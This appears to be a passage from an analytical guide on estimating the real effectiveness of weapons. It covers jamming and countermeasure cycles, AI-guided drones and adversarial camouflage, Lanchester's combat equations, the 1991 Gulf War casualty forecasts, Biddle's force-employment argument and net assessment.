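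How much jamming reduced the effectiveness of HIMARS rockets depended on the target. Jamming could push a rocket 50 feet or more off course, which matters little against a large depot but puts the warhead in the water if the target is a pontoon bridge. Engineers repeatedly updated the software of both launchers and rockets, including during the week in May 2023 when CNN reported on the problem, according to Euromaidan Press (2023). Hardware upgrades take longer. The U.S. Army bought 376 anti-jamming kits for its HIMARS launchers over two years and planned to buy 284 more for its rocket launchers between 2025 and 2029, according to Marine Corps Times' *US allies rush to refit their big guns with GPS protections* (2025).

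Nearly 90 percent of the GBU-39 small bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, though Ukraine had had them for only about five months when the assessments ended in April 2024. The GLSDB, the same bomb launched from the ground by rocket, missed often enough that Ukraine needed a new version. Reuters blamed jamming in *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (2024). The Pentagon's acquisition chief, apparently speaking of the same weapon, also mentioned tactical and logistical problems, and said that people fighting for their lives "try it three times and then they just throw it aside".

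The repair took about ten months. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported in March 2025 that shipments of the upgraded bomb were about to resume. Engineers had reinforced connections inside the weapon and test-fired 19 of the bombs, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*. Even if all 19 had hit, the 3/*n* rule would allow a failure rate of up to about 16 percent, and only against the jamming used in the tests. Test jamming can easily be too mild. DOT&E told the Army that in future jamming tests of a newer rocket, hills or other terrain should not shield the rocket from the jammers.

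### From radio control to fibre-optic cable

Drones that depend on a radio link have been through many cycles of countermeasure and adaptation. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer described some of his unit's methods. Some Russian drones turn back to the last place with a stable signal when they lose their link. His crews jam such a drone until it turns, stop until it comes forward again, and repeat this until it runs out of fuel. For a time they could also imitate the operator and order a drone to reconnect, after which it fell to the ground. Once the unit had set up a new jammer, Russian drones began to fly around its position.

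Software is shortening each round of countermeasures. Watling and Sylvia describe radios that record an enemy signal, help engineers program a countermeasure, and follow the signal as it changes frequency. Patt told Congress that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before someone had to reprogram or replace it.

Fibre-optic drones have no radio signal to jam because they trail a thin glass cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. They now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). However, the spool adds weight, the cable's length limits the range, and the fibre can catch on trees or wreckage. Jamming therefore still hinders the other side by pushing it to accept these drawbacks, even if it no longer brings the drones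 down.

Both sides have since adapted to the cable. Ukraine uses fibre-optic drones for ambushes, as 24 Канал reported in September 2026, probably because a drone waiting beside a road emits no radio signal that would reveal it. Ukraine has also put out a fence-like device that snags and cuts the cables of enemy drones, according to Radio Svoboda. The sequence from radio to jammer to cable to fence is well documented and is good evidence that countermeasures keep coming. But neither side seems to have published hit rates for each stage, so it is hard to tell how much each countermeasure achieves.

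### A model of decay and repair

A simple formula turns these observations into a forecast:

p(t) = p₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here p₀ is the starting hit rate, *t* is the time since the enemy began to respond, and *h* is the half-life, the time in which the rate halves. A weapon that starts at 70 percent and has a half-life of three months will hit 35 percent of the time after three months, 17.5 percent after six, and about 4 percent after a year. If its crews fire the same number every month, the average over the year is

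0.70 × 3 / (12 × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−12/3)) ≈ 0.24

or about 24 percent. The starting rate would be correct on the first day and almost three times too high for the year. An army that fired its whole stock in the first month would average about 63 percent, which is one reason to keep a new weapon secret until there are enough to matter.

The half-life has to be estimated from past cases. Excalibur's fall from 55 to 6 percent in seven months is 3.2 halvings, or a half-life of about 2.2 months. Patt's version of the fall gives only 12 days. In a more recent case, Ukraine shot down 55 percent of Russia's jet-powered attack drones in September 2026, and on 6 December its commander-in-chief put the figure at 80 percent, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). The share getting through fell from 45 to 20 percent, a half-life of a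 little over two months. The two announcements may not count drones in the same way, and the trend could reverse. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warned in October that trouble with Starlink, the satellite internet service, threatened the gains.

Three of the assumptions behind the formula are often wrong. One is that performance starts to decay at first use. Excalibur worked well for about a year before its performance fell. An analyst who assumed a three-month half-life from its arrival would have forecast a rate of 7 percent for January 2023, when the measured rate was 55 percent. The delay was only weeks for the JDAM, probably because Russian jammers were already in place.

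The formula also assumes that the decline is smooth. RUSI's *Iskander* found that Ukraine intercepted 14 of 78 Russian ballistic missiles of one type between 1 and 24 October 2025, including six of 11 on 22 October. Often either all the missiles in an attack got through or none did. The formula can describe a monthly average, but it can't predict the result on a particular day.

The third assumption is that nobody repairs the weapon. Suppose that each update restores the starting rate in full and that the enemy then needs three months to halve it again. The average hit rate over a year depends on how often the updates come:

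| Starting rate | Update every month | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | No update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 65% | 49% | 30% |
| 70% | 63% | 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 36% | 27% | 17% |

A weapon with an initial hit rate of 50 percent and monthly updates beats, by 15 percentage points, one that starts at 90 percent and gets no updates. With monthly updates, even a weapon that started at 34 percent would match the 90 percent one. An analyst comparing two products should ask each company how long its last few fixes took, from the first complaint to when crews had the new version, because update speed may matter more than the advertised hit rate.

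Updates seldom restore a weapon's full performance. If each quarterly update brings the 70 percent weapon back to only 90 percent of its previous peak, the yearly average is 43 percent instead of 50. The table's figures are therefore best read as upper limits for each schedule.

### How AI changes the cycle

Onboard guidance removes the weak point that jammers exploit. This advantage has the most evidence behind it because terminal guidance has spread on FPVs. Older weapons also benefited from onboard guidance. Ukrainian officials said Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible to jamming because it also compares the terrain below with a stored map.

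The pilot of an AI-guided FPV drone needs the radio link until the drone locks onto its target, and an enemy who can't jam a drone can shoot it, hang nets in its way or stay under cover. Russian air defences also shot down some Storm Shadow missiles. AI-guided drones probably lose effectiveness more slowly than radio-controlled ones, but without published monthly hit rates nobody can say how long their effectiveness takes to halve.

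In principle, developers can also retrain a recognition model and send it to the front within days, but the evidence for this is indirect. Patt testified that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drone software reached about 50 percent effectiveness, while those that relied on companies struggled to reach 20 percent. Those figures concern drone software in general, however, and units with good programmers are probably better at other things too. Fixing the Lancet may have taken longer. About a year passed between the disappearance of its lock-on display and Hambling's judgement that engineers had fixed the faults, though they may have finished much earlier.

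Retraining the model is often the quickest part of an update. Before that, somebody has to notice that the drones are missing their targets, collect images of whatever fooled them and label those images correctly. Afterwards, somebody has to rerun the old test cases on the new version. AI-guided drones often lose their video link before impact, so a force that wants to retrain quickly needs a second drone to watch some of the attacks, or recorders that survive them.

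AI also gives the enemy something new to attack, the recognition model. The simplest attacks use inflatable decoys, or disguises like those of the Marines who evaded DARPA's detector. A more technical method, adversarial camouflage, uses a computer to search for a pattern that makes a detection model miss a vehicle. The computer renders the vehicle with a trial pattern, measures the model's confidence in detecting it, and adjusts the colours to lower that confidence. It repeats these steps thousands of times.

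Camouflage patterns designed to defeat AI detectors work in the laboratory. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes patterns that researchers designed against one detection model and then tested on several others, because an army will seldom know which model its enemy uses. The researchers photographed a simulated car from all sides at up to 60 degrees above the horizon, and printed the patterns on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. *VFACamou* (2026) describes similar patterns for clothing designed to hide soldiers from drones, and reports significantly lower detection rates with eight detectors.

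A pattern that fools a detector on a toy Audi may not work on a muddy tank under a net. Printers can't reproduce every colour that a computer proposes, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) addresses this limit for patterns seen from almost directly above. A printed pattern may also do little against a thermal camera, which detects heat. *VFACamou* points out that many earlier patterns were so garish that people noticed them easily. Such a pattern would be nearly useless against a drone whose pilot picks the target, but more effective against one that searches on its own. Public sources don't record how often adversarial camouflage has worked in combat, so an analyst should treat it as a plausible threat of unknown size.

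If such a pattern did work in war, drone performance might fall abruptly, because the pattern would protect every vehicle wearing it against every drone running the same model, whereas a jammer protects only the area around it. But an army would have to repaint or cover thousands of vehicles, while the drone's makers could respond with one software update. That suggests an advantage for the side with the drones, provided its engineers quickly find out what went wrong.

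Until better data exist, an analyst can use the half-life from the GPS and jet-drone cases and vary the update cycle. For example, a munition that hit with 80 percent of its shots in realistic trials would start at 56 percent in war, assuming a test-to-war ratio of 0.7, the middle of the range for older weapons. With a half-life of three months, its average hit rate over the first year after the enemy responds would be about 40 percent if full updates arrive every quarter and about 19 percent if none arrive. If the maker won't say how often it updates its software, the forecast should include both figures.

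## Estimating what a better weapon changes in a battle

Even a hit rate corrected for wartime conditions and countermeasures shows only how many munitions it takes to destroy a target. A commander also needs to know who is likely to win the battle and with what losses. Analysts have tried to calculate both since the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published two equations that many combat models still build on.

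### Lanchester's square law

Suppose that *A* and *B* are the numbers of shooters still fighting on two sides. Each shooter on side A puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each shooter on side B puts out *b*. Then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses shooters at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing at it and how effective they are. Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating both sides shows that the quantity

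aA² − bB²

stays the same throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". Numbers count twice because an extra shooter adds fire and also gives the enemy one more target to deal with. A better weapon only adds fire.

Suppose that 1,000 shooters with weapons twice as effective (a = 2) face 1,500 with ordinary ones (b = 1). The better-armed force has a strength of 2 × 1,000² = 2,000,000, and the larger force has 1,500² = 2,250,000. The larger force wins, and because the difference of 250,000 is the square of 500, it has 500 shooters left when the last of the 1,000 falls.

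Small changes to this example reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Winner | Shooters left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary force | 500 |
| The better weapons are 2.5 times as effective, not twice | Better-armed force | 316 |
| Neither side can see individual targets | Better-armed force | 250 |
| The 1,500 arrive in two waves of 750 | Better-armed force | 661 |
| The 1,000 take cover, which halves the enemy's effectiveness | Better-armed force | 661 |
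| The better weapons start at 2.5 times, but the enemy cancels the advantage after the first 200 losses | Ordinary force | 843 |

In the second row, raising effectiveness from 2 to 2.5 turns annihilation into victory, so a forecast would have to be precise enough to distinguish those two values. But the estimated first-year hit rate of a loitering munition can differ by a factor of two depending on how often its maker updates the software.

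The other rows each drop one of the square law's assumptions. The law assumes that every shooter can see every target and moves to a new one as soon as the last is out of action. Artillery firing into a wood can't do that, and its shells hit more people if there are more people in the wood. Losses then follow Lanchester's linear law, in which they depend on the product of the two sides' numbers, and a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, here 2,000 against 1,500. The square law also assumes that everyone fights at once, that nobody takes cover, and that nobody learns. In this example, taking cover helps exactly as much as catching the enemy in two halves, and both depend on the troops, not on the weapon.

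Even the "2" is hard to derive from a hit rate. Suppose a drone crew can make three attempts at each target it finds. With a hit rate of 40 percent, it will destroy 78 percent of those targets, and with 80 percent it will destroy 99 percent. If targets are scarce, doubling the hit rate raises the crew's effectiveness by only about a quarter, although it also saves a lot of drones.

The law has fit poorly when historians have compared it with real battles. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) examined 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of them lasting two or three days. The square law predicts that the larger force will lose fewer men, and the linear law predicts that the ratio of losses will not depend on force size. In the Italian data, the larger force tended weakly to lose more. The force ratio explained about 7 percent of the variation in the casualty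 ratio, and the attackers' numerical advantage was also a poor predictor of who won. Fain concluded that tactics, which analysts of force size had not always taken seriously, appeared to be an important factor.

### The forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition prepared to expel it. In the months before the war began in 1991, several analysts published casualty estimates using different methods, which makes the war an unusually good test of those methods.

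The first estimates were official. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* describes a press report from early September 1990 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council expected 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. The figures reportedly came from the Pentagon's computer models and were probably based on a frontal attack by a single Army corps and a Marine force, a plan that the government later dropped for a larger flanking attack. But the estimates barely changed. In December, military medical staff reportedly expected 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 dead, and as late as mid-February the Army's personnel command was forecasting 20,000 in the first five days of combat.

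Barry Posen, a political scientist, took the loss rates of the Allies in Normandy in 1944 and of Israel in 1967 and 1973 as a rough baseline. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used his Adaptive Dynamic Model. He had built it to replace Lanchester's equations, partly because they ignore retreat. In his model, the attacker presses harder or eases off, and the defender holds or gives up ground, depending on the losses each is willing to bear. Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel and military historian, used a model that scores the two sides' weapons, adjusts for circumstances such as terrain and posture, and draws its loss rates from past battles.

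Dupuy published separate casualty estimates for different plans. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* lists them, from 380 for a ten-day air campaign alone to 16,645 at the top of the range for a frontal assault. He thought the true figure would probably fall within 50 percent of his estimate for whichever plan the coalition chose.

John Mearsheimer, another political scientist, made his forecast without a model. In *Liberation in Less Than a Week*, published on 8 February, Mearsheimer (1991) argued that the ground war would take under a week and probably kill fewer than 1,000 Americans.

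| Forecast | Method | Length of ground war | American dead | Dead and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Computer models and staff planning | Not published | 7,000 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Posen | Loss rates from earlier wars | About 20 days | 1,000 in the best case | 4,000–10,000 |
| Epstein | Adaptive Dynamic Model | 15–21 days | 1,049–4,136 | 3,000–16,000 |
| Dupuy, plans with a ground attack | Historical model | 10–30 days | 564–2,068 | 2,422–11,290 |
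| Mearsheimer | Qualitative comparison | Under a week | Under 1,000 | Not given |
| **Actual result** | | **Four days** | **148** | **615** |

The actual figures come from the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* and cover combat losses in the whole war, including the 38-day air campaign. The low end of Epstein's range was about five times too high for total casualties, and the Pentagon's was more than 30 times too high. Even allowing for his 50 percent margin, Dupuy's lowest figure for any plan that included a ground attack was 1,451, more than twice the actual total.

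### Why the forecast without a model came closest

Mearsheimer's number was less unusual than its reputation suggests. In *The Military Option*, Aspin (1991), then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, quotes Posen as saying that with surprise, skill and luck the campaign could leave fewer than 1,000 dead. Aspin's own scenario of a rapid victory had 500 to 1,000 deaths. Mearsheimer called a toll this low the probable result, while the others treated it as one of several possibilities.

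He was willing to do so because he started from how the two armies fought. The Iraqis defended fortified positions well, he wrote, but were inept at mobile tank battles, for which the Americans had trained for 40 years. American tanks could also fight better at night than Iraq's best tank. He therefore expected many Iraqi units to surrender once the coalition broke through. Dupuy's model also included troop quality, but Dupuy later said he had underestimated the coalition's advantage in troop quality and the effects of bombing and surprise.

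The article appeared three weeks into the air campaign, so Mearsheimer could already cite the flight of Iraq's best aircraft to Iran and a ground clash at Khafji. This evidence gave him an advantage over the others, but he had made much the same forecast in the Chicago Tribune on 15 January, before the bombing began.

He was also wrong about how the battle would go. He expected a breakthrough on a 20-mile stretch of the Saudi-Kuwaiti border, followed by little serious fighting, and he thought Iraq's elite Republican Guard would stay out of it. The main American attack instead swung through the desert to the west, and its heaviest fighting was against the Guard. His casualty forecast was nearly right even though part of the reasoning behind it was wrong.

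Luck also played a part. The Los Angeles Times' *Doomsday for War Forecasts*, written as the fighting ended, lists Iraq's failure to use chemical weapons among the biggest surprises. American commanders could not explain it, though a change in the wind that would have blown the gas back on the Iraqis may have been part of the reason. Saddam Hussein also built fixed defences and then defended them badly. With so many forecasts, one was likely to be close to the result. A single war is too little evidence that qualitative judgement generally beats models, and qualitative judgements of the Russian army in 2022 were badly wrong.

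Epstein defended his model by saying that the Iraqis hadn't resisted: "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." That fairly describes the model's scope, but a government deciding whether to fight needs a forecast that includes the chance that the enemy gives up. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, attributes the result mainly to Iraq's poor morale and leadership, and argues that the Iraqi forces had little intention of fighting even before the bombing began.

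### The base of sand

The modellers also overestimated the number of Iraqi troops. Dupuy put Iraq's forces at 480,000 and the coalition's at 435,000. An Air Force survey later found that at most 336,000 Iraqis were in or near Kuwait in January, and that desertion and bombing had left only 200,000 to 220,000 by the time of the ground attack. The coalition had about 540,000. In a square-law model, correcting both troop counts improves the coalition's relative strength about eightfold, with no change to the assumptions about weapons.

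The error arose partly because, according to Mueller, Iraqi units granted leave generously and many soldiers never came back. Washington had also banned reconnaissance flights over Iraq and Kuwait before the war for fear of provoking it too early. The Pentagon's models presumably used similar counts, since its official estimate of Iraqi strength was about 545,000.

Davis and Blumenthal (1991) had already warned in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, that the Pentagon was investing in faster computers and networked war games while paying little attention to whether the models were accurate. The Pentagon spent very little on collecting data from real battles to test them. Typical ground-combat models calculated losses in great detail but used stereotypes for command, tactics and strategy, which history suggested mattered at least as much. Organisations often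 accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one.

Combat models had some embarrassing failures. When NATO asked in 1989 for the minimum force it needed to hold its line, the answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. In November 1990, when the United States was contemplating an attack, the models in general use dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive. Detailed models also often produced losses far higher than any on record. In *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, Kuhn (1992) compared American casualty estimates and simulations with data from the Second World War, Korea, the Middle East and large exercises, and concluded that the estimates and simulations did not reproduce the patterns in the data.

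The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) traces this complaint back at least to 1975, when John Stockfisch of RAND called for moving talent from model building to empirical research. The institute continues Dupuy's work with historical data, so it has a stake in this argument, but the 1991 results support it.

After the war, Dupuy reran his model for the ground phase with corrected assumptions and got 70 dead and 417 wounded, very close to the actual casualties. He did not publish the details, and it is easy to improve a model's fit once the outcome is known. Davis and Blumenthal had noted in a footnote that models that account for terrain, training and organisation can explain past battles, but planners may not know those values in advance.

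### Biddle on technology and force employment

Coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were far lower than forecasters had expected. The coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240 to enemy action, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its 1967 victory. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) argued that neither better weapons nor bad Iraqi soldiers alone could explain losses so much lower than in past wars. He argued that the two together could, because mistakes do an army much more harm when its enemy has advanced weapons.

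The mistakes were in what analysts call force employment, which is how troops use their weapons, including tactics, training, cover, and coordination between tanks, infantry and artillery. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away in the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. The Guard's forward observers also failed to warn the main force. At the Battle of 73 Easting, one American troop of nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

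Biddle compared units within the war to separate the two causes. The Marines mostly had tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights or armour of the Army's newest model, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In the Army's own exercises in California, crews with the newest tanks almost always lost to an opposing force with simulated Soviet-built tanks, because the opposing force was very well trained. Biddle also argued that many Iraqis fought. Border conscripts surrendered in large numbers, but the crews of at least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, which is more tanks than the German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Much of Mueller's account is compatible with this, though it fits the conscripts better than the Guard.

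Analysts then refought 73 Easting in a computer simulation, changing one or two things at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning, poor positions | 2 |
| The same | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| The same | No warning only | 5 |
| The same | Neither | almost 50 |
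| Control of the air only | No warning, poor positions | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | No warning, poor positions | 40 |
| Both, but the Americans advance in a strung-out column | No warning, poor positions | more than 25 |

With identical American weapons, losses ranged from 2 to almost 50 depending on whether the Iraqis dug in and posted effective lookouts. Thermal sights saved 14 vehicles when the Iraqis did neither and 37 when they did only one. An analyst in 1990 therefore could not have given a single number for the value of thermal sights without specifying the enemy.

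The simulation is a combat model, so the base-of-sand critique applies to it. Its count of almost 50 vehicles would be a poor forecast of any real battle. Comparing runs is safer, because an error in, say, the accuracy of tank guns affects all of them. Such an error could still distort the comparison if it mattered more in some runs than in others.

Daryl Press argued that either cause alone would have been enough. Marines without advanced equipment had repelled an Iraqi counterattack at the Burqan oil field, and at Wadi al-Batin Iraqi tanks had fought at close range without stopping the Americans. Biddle's *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) replies that Burqan was a defensive battle, in which low losses are common, whereas the coalition mostly attacked prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits, so the battle was a poor test of what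 a skilled defence could do. Those few hits still knocked out four of the newest American tanks. On the loss rate, Biddle's argument is the stronger one. Press may well be right that the coalition would have won easily without one of its two advantages, but that is a less surprising claim.

### Whether drones have changed the argument

The war in Ukraine has reopened the question, because drones are cheap, accurate and numerous in a way that no weapon was in 1991. Biddle restated his position in *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), arguing that tank losses in Ukraine were heavy but similar to those of the world wars, and that attacks still succeeded or failed mainly according to how well the defenders had prepared. Ukraine broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022. The following summer, its offensive in the south stalled against deep, mined defences, although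 it had more Western equipment.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the opposing case in the same magazine in 2024, in *Battles of Precise Mass*. He argues that armies used to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but commercial electronics, cheap manufacturing and AI guidance now let them have many accurate ones, which changes what a small or poor force can do. The scale of Ukraine's drone strikes in 2025 fits his argument well.

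Horowitz's case is strongest where drones weaken the defences that Biddle's argument relies on. In the simulated battle, well-handled Iraqi tanks survived by staying below ground level until the Americans came close, but a drone overhead can see into their holes. If small drones watch the front day and night, concealment protects less, and even a skilled defender may lose tanks that it would have kept in 1991. Troops have responded with nets, decoys, jammers and smaller, more scattered positions. These measures, which Biddle would count as force employment, reduce losses, but scattering troops also makes it harder to mass them for an attack.

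AI adds a second challenge because it may substitute for skill instead of making skill more valuable. Without AI, new FPV pilots hit far less often than experienced ones, which fits Biddle's theory. Terminal guidance seems to help weak pilots most, and if it brings novices close to the experts, piloting skill will matter less. Crews will still need to find targets, keep their equipment supplied and avoid being killed, and software has helped less with those tasks so far.

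The part of Biddle's argument that has held up best is that the same weapon gives very different results depending on who uses it. His stronger claim, that a skilled defender can cancel most of an advanced attacker's advantage, is less certain now than it was in 1996. To settle it, researchers would need loss rates for brigades with the same drones but different levels of training, and neither Ukraine nor Russia seems to have published them.

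### Bounds and sensitivities

Davis and Blumenthal wanted planners to use combat models more for exploration and "less as answer machines." An analyst judging an AI system would therefore run even a simple model many times to find how good or bad the result could be and which inputs matter most.

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Brookings' *Counting Casualties* estimated that roughly 100 to 5,000 Americans would die, depending mostly on how hard the Iraqis fought in the cities. About 140 had died when President George W. Bush declared major combat over that May. The range was wide, but it included the actual toll, unlike most of the 1991 estimates, and the paper identified the main factor to watch.

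The same approach works for a munition. In an invented example, 500 armoured vehicles attack a brigade that has 1,000 AI-guided loitering munitions. The number of vehicles destroyed is 1,000 times the share of munitions that crews launch before the battle is decided, times the hit rate, times the share of hits that land on vehicles not already disabled. The hit rates below are the earlier estimates for a munition with and without regular updates, plus a middle value of 30 percent.

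| Input | Low | Middle | High | Vehicles destroyed when only this input varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions launched in time | 50% | 75% | 100% | 120–240 |
| Hit rate | 19% | 30% | 40% | 114–240 |
| Hits on vehicles still in action | 60% | 80% | 100% | 135–225 |

The brigade destroys 180 vehicles with every input at its middle value, 57 with every input low, and 400 with every input high. The number of munitions launched in time matters nearly as much as the hit rate, but sellers rarely mention it. An army could measure it in an exercise without firing a live warhead.

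Whether destroying 180 vehicles is enough depends on when the attackers give up, which the formula leaves out. If they stop after losing 50, as a demoralised army might, the munitions stop the attack even in the worst case. If they stop at 150, the attack succeeds when any one of the three inputs is low. If they continue until they have lost 250, no single improvement is enough to stop them, including a hit rate of 40 percent.

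## Comparing two opposing forces by net assessment

In the example of the brigade and its 1,000 munitions, the outcome depended on how many losses the attackers would accept before giving up. An analyst cannot learn that number by studying the munition, so they have to study the attacking army as well. Net assessment compares two opposing forces in a specific situation and covers their organisation, doctrine and trends as well as their equipment. Much of the approach comes from Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND who later ran a small Pentagon office for four decades.

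### Why counting forces does not measure power

Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, argued that a country has military power only relative to a particular opponent in a particular situation. Saying that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960 meant little if other countries had improved too. Country A might even be stronger than B, and B stronger than C, without A being stronger than C.

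Most published comparisons of opposing forces listed troops, divisions, aircraft and budgets. Marshall called such lists an evasion of the problem, because readers still had to judge how a fight between them would go. He pointed out that in 1940 Germany had quickly beaten French and British forces roughly equal to its own.

He was more interested in a method that took distance into account. Analysts drew a line on a map through the places where a country could keep a fixed number of units supplied, given the available transport. They then did the same for its rival. Where the two lines met, both countries could support the same force. For the United States and China, that point lay surprisingly far inside Asia, even near India's northern border.

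Calculations of battles tended to "assume equally adroit handling and use of the forces on both sides", though history suggested that the two sides usually differed in skill. Lanchester's equations make the same assumption unless someone adjusts the effectiveness terms by hand. Biddle's simulations later showed how much the handling of forces can matter. Marshall wanted estimates that allowed for the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine and stodgy planning.

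He also objected to treating a government as a single rational person. He and a colleague, Joseph Loftus, reconstructed how Soviet forces had developed after 1945 and found published doctrine a poor guide to those changes. Soviet military journals were stagnant under Stalin, even as the country began its atomic and missile programmes. In the mid-1950s officers debated doctrine at length, but the forces hardly changed. A tank marshal who wrote against relying on rockets was probably speaking for the tank forces, which competed with the rocket forces for money. The same caution applies to Chinese articles and broadcasts about drone swarms. The university behind January's televised trial of 200 drones may have been seeking a bigger budget as much as trying to impress Taiwan.

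Armed forces also tend to copy each other's purchases. If a rival buys bombers, they buy bombers, though air defences might be more useful. Marshall thought that copying let planners avoid uncertain calculations about what would work. A ministry that orders drone swarms because its rival has them may be avoiding the same calculations.

### The Pentagon's net assessment office

Marshall came to Washington in 1971 to set up an office in President Nixon's White House and moved it to the Pentagon two years later, according to *Obama defunding the Pentagon's net assessment brains* (Carafano, 2013). He directed the Office of Net Assessment until January 2015. It compared the United States first with the Soviet Union and later with China. According to an essay from CNAS (2025), its original task was to assess the current state of the competition, the trends, each side's advantages, and likely problems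 and opportunities. The office had about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million.

On 13 March 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment disestablished and its staff reassigned. He also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it in line with his priorities (Breaking Defense, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed the saving of more than $20 million a year, and Fox News (2025) reported Republican complaints that the office had worked on projects unrelated to its mission. Yang (2025) argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and raise the risk of miscalculation.

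The office's present status is unclear. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form, with a smaller budget. But a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials, published in June, still gives the director's post as abolished and does not mention a restoration. Both could be right if the office now exists at a lower rank, without a director who advises the defence secretary. Either way, outsiders should not assume that the Pentagon has a current classified net assessment of AI weapons.

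### The steps

The following steps draw on Marshall's paper and on the task the office was given.

1. **Choose the situation.** Name the opponents, the place, the season, the warning time, what each side wants, and how long the fight might last.
2. **Describe both forces as organisations.** Find out who trains the crews, repairs the equipment and may order an attack, and what the units have practised. Spend as much effort on the side that looks weaker.
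3. **Find the asymmetries.** Look for places where one side's strength meets the other's weakness, including differences in geography, production and willingness to accept losses.
4. **Follow the trends.** Look at stocks, output and training over several years. Marshall doubted that anyone could forecast a rival's forces more than four or five years ahead.
5. **State what would change the balance.** Write down the few developments that would reverse the conclusion, and how an outsider would notice them.

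The analyst usually considers claims about an AI system at the third step. By then the analyst knows what the system would have to do and can ignore claims about anything else.

### The quick Russian victory that experts expected

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most prominent Western analysts expected Russia to win within days or weeks. It failed to take Kyiv and withdrew from the surrounding area that spring. Cohen and O'Brien (2024) tried to explain in *The Russia-Ukraine War* how the experts had been so wrong and so certain. The two historians reviewed 181 publications from think tanks, newspapers and magazines, and held three workshops with some of the analysts, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024).

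Many analysts began by comparing total forces. Russia had about 900,000 active troops to Ukraine's 209,000, a ratio of more than four to one, and 1,857 combat aircraft to 160. But in late December 2021 Russia had only about 175,000 troops near the border, fewer than Ukraine's whole active force, to cover a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres. Ukraine could not put all its soldiers in the path of the invasion, but it also had 900,000 reservists. Specifying the invasion scenario would by itself have removed most of Russia's apparent advantage.

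The historian Hew Strachan, who wrote the report's foreword, lists eight mistaken assumptions, several of them about the quality of the forces. Observers noticed that Russia had been modernising its forces since 2008 and had professional soldiers with experience in Syria, but they gave much less thought to Ukraine's eight years of fighting in the Donbas. American, British and Canadian teams had trained Ukrainian units throughout those years, but Britain, at least, treated its trainers' reports as diplomatic reporting and did not use them to judge how well Ukraine would fight. Analysts also treated Ukraine's size as a weakness, though a large territory had helped Russia defend itself in 1812 and the Soviet Union in 1941.

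Another mistake was mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent will fight as one's own side would. Commentators predicted a Russian "shock and awe" air campaign like the one that opened the American war in Iraq in 2003. Many also expected Kyiv to fall and a Ukrainian insurgency to follow, as the Americans had faced in Iraq.

Cohen and O'Brien put much of the blame on how the experts worked. A small group of think-tank specialists on the Russian military shaped the public view. Most had studied political science, few had been soldiers, and hardly any knew the Ukrainian army. They cited and approved one another's work. Much of their funding came from the Pentagon, which gave them little reason to play down Russia's strength. Some of the most optimistic commentators on Ukraine were soldiers who had helped train its army. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion*, an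 opinion article that supports the report, adds that American intelligence agencies do not generally study friendly countries in depth.

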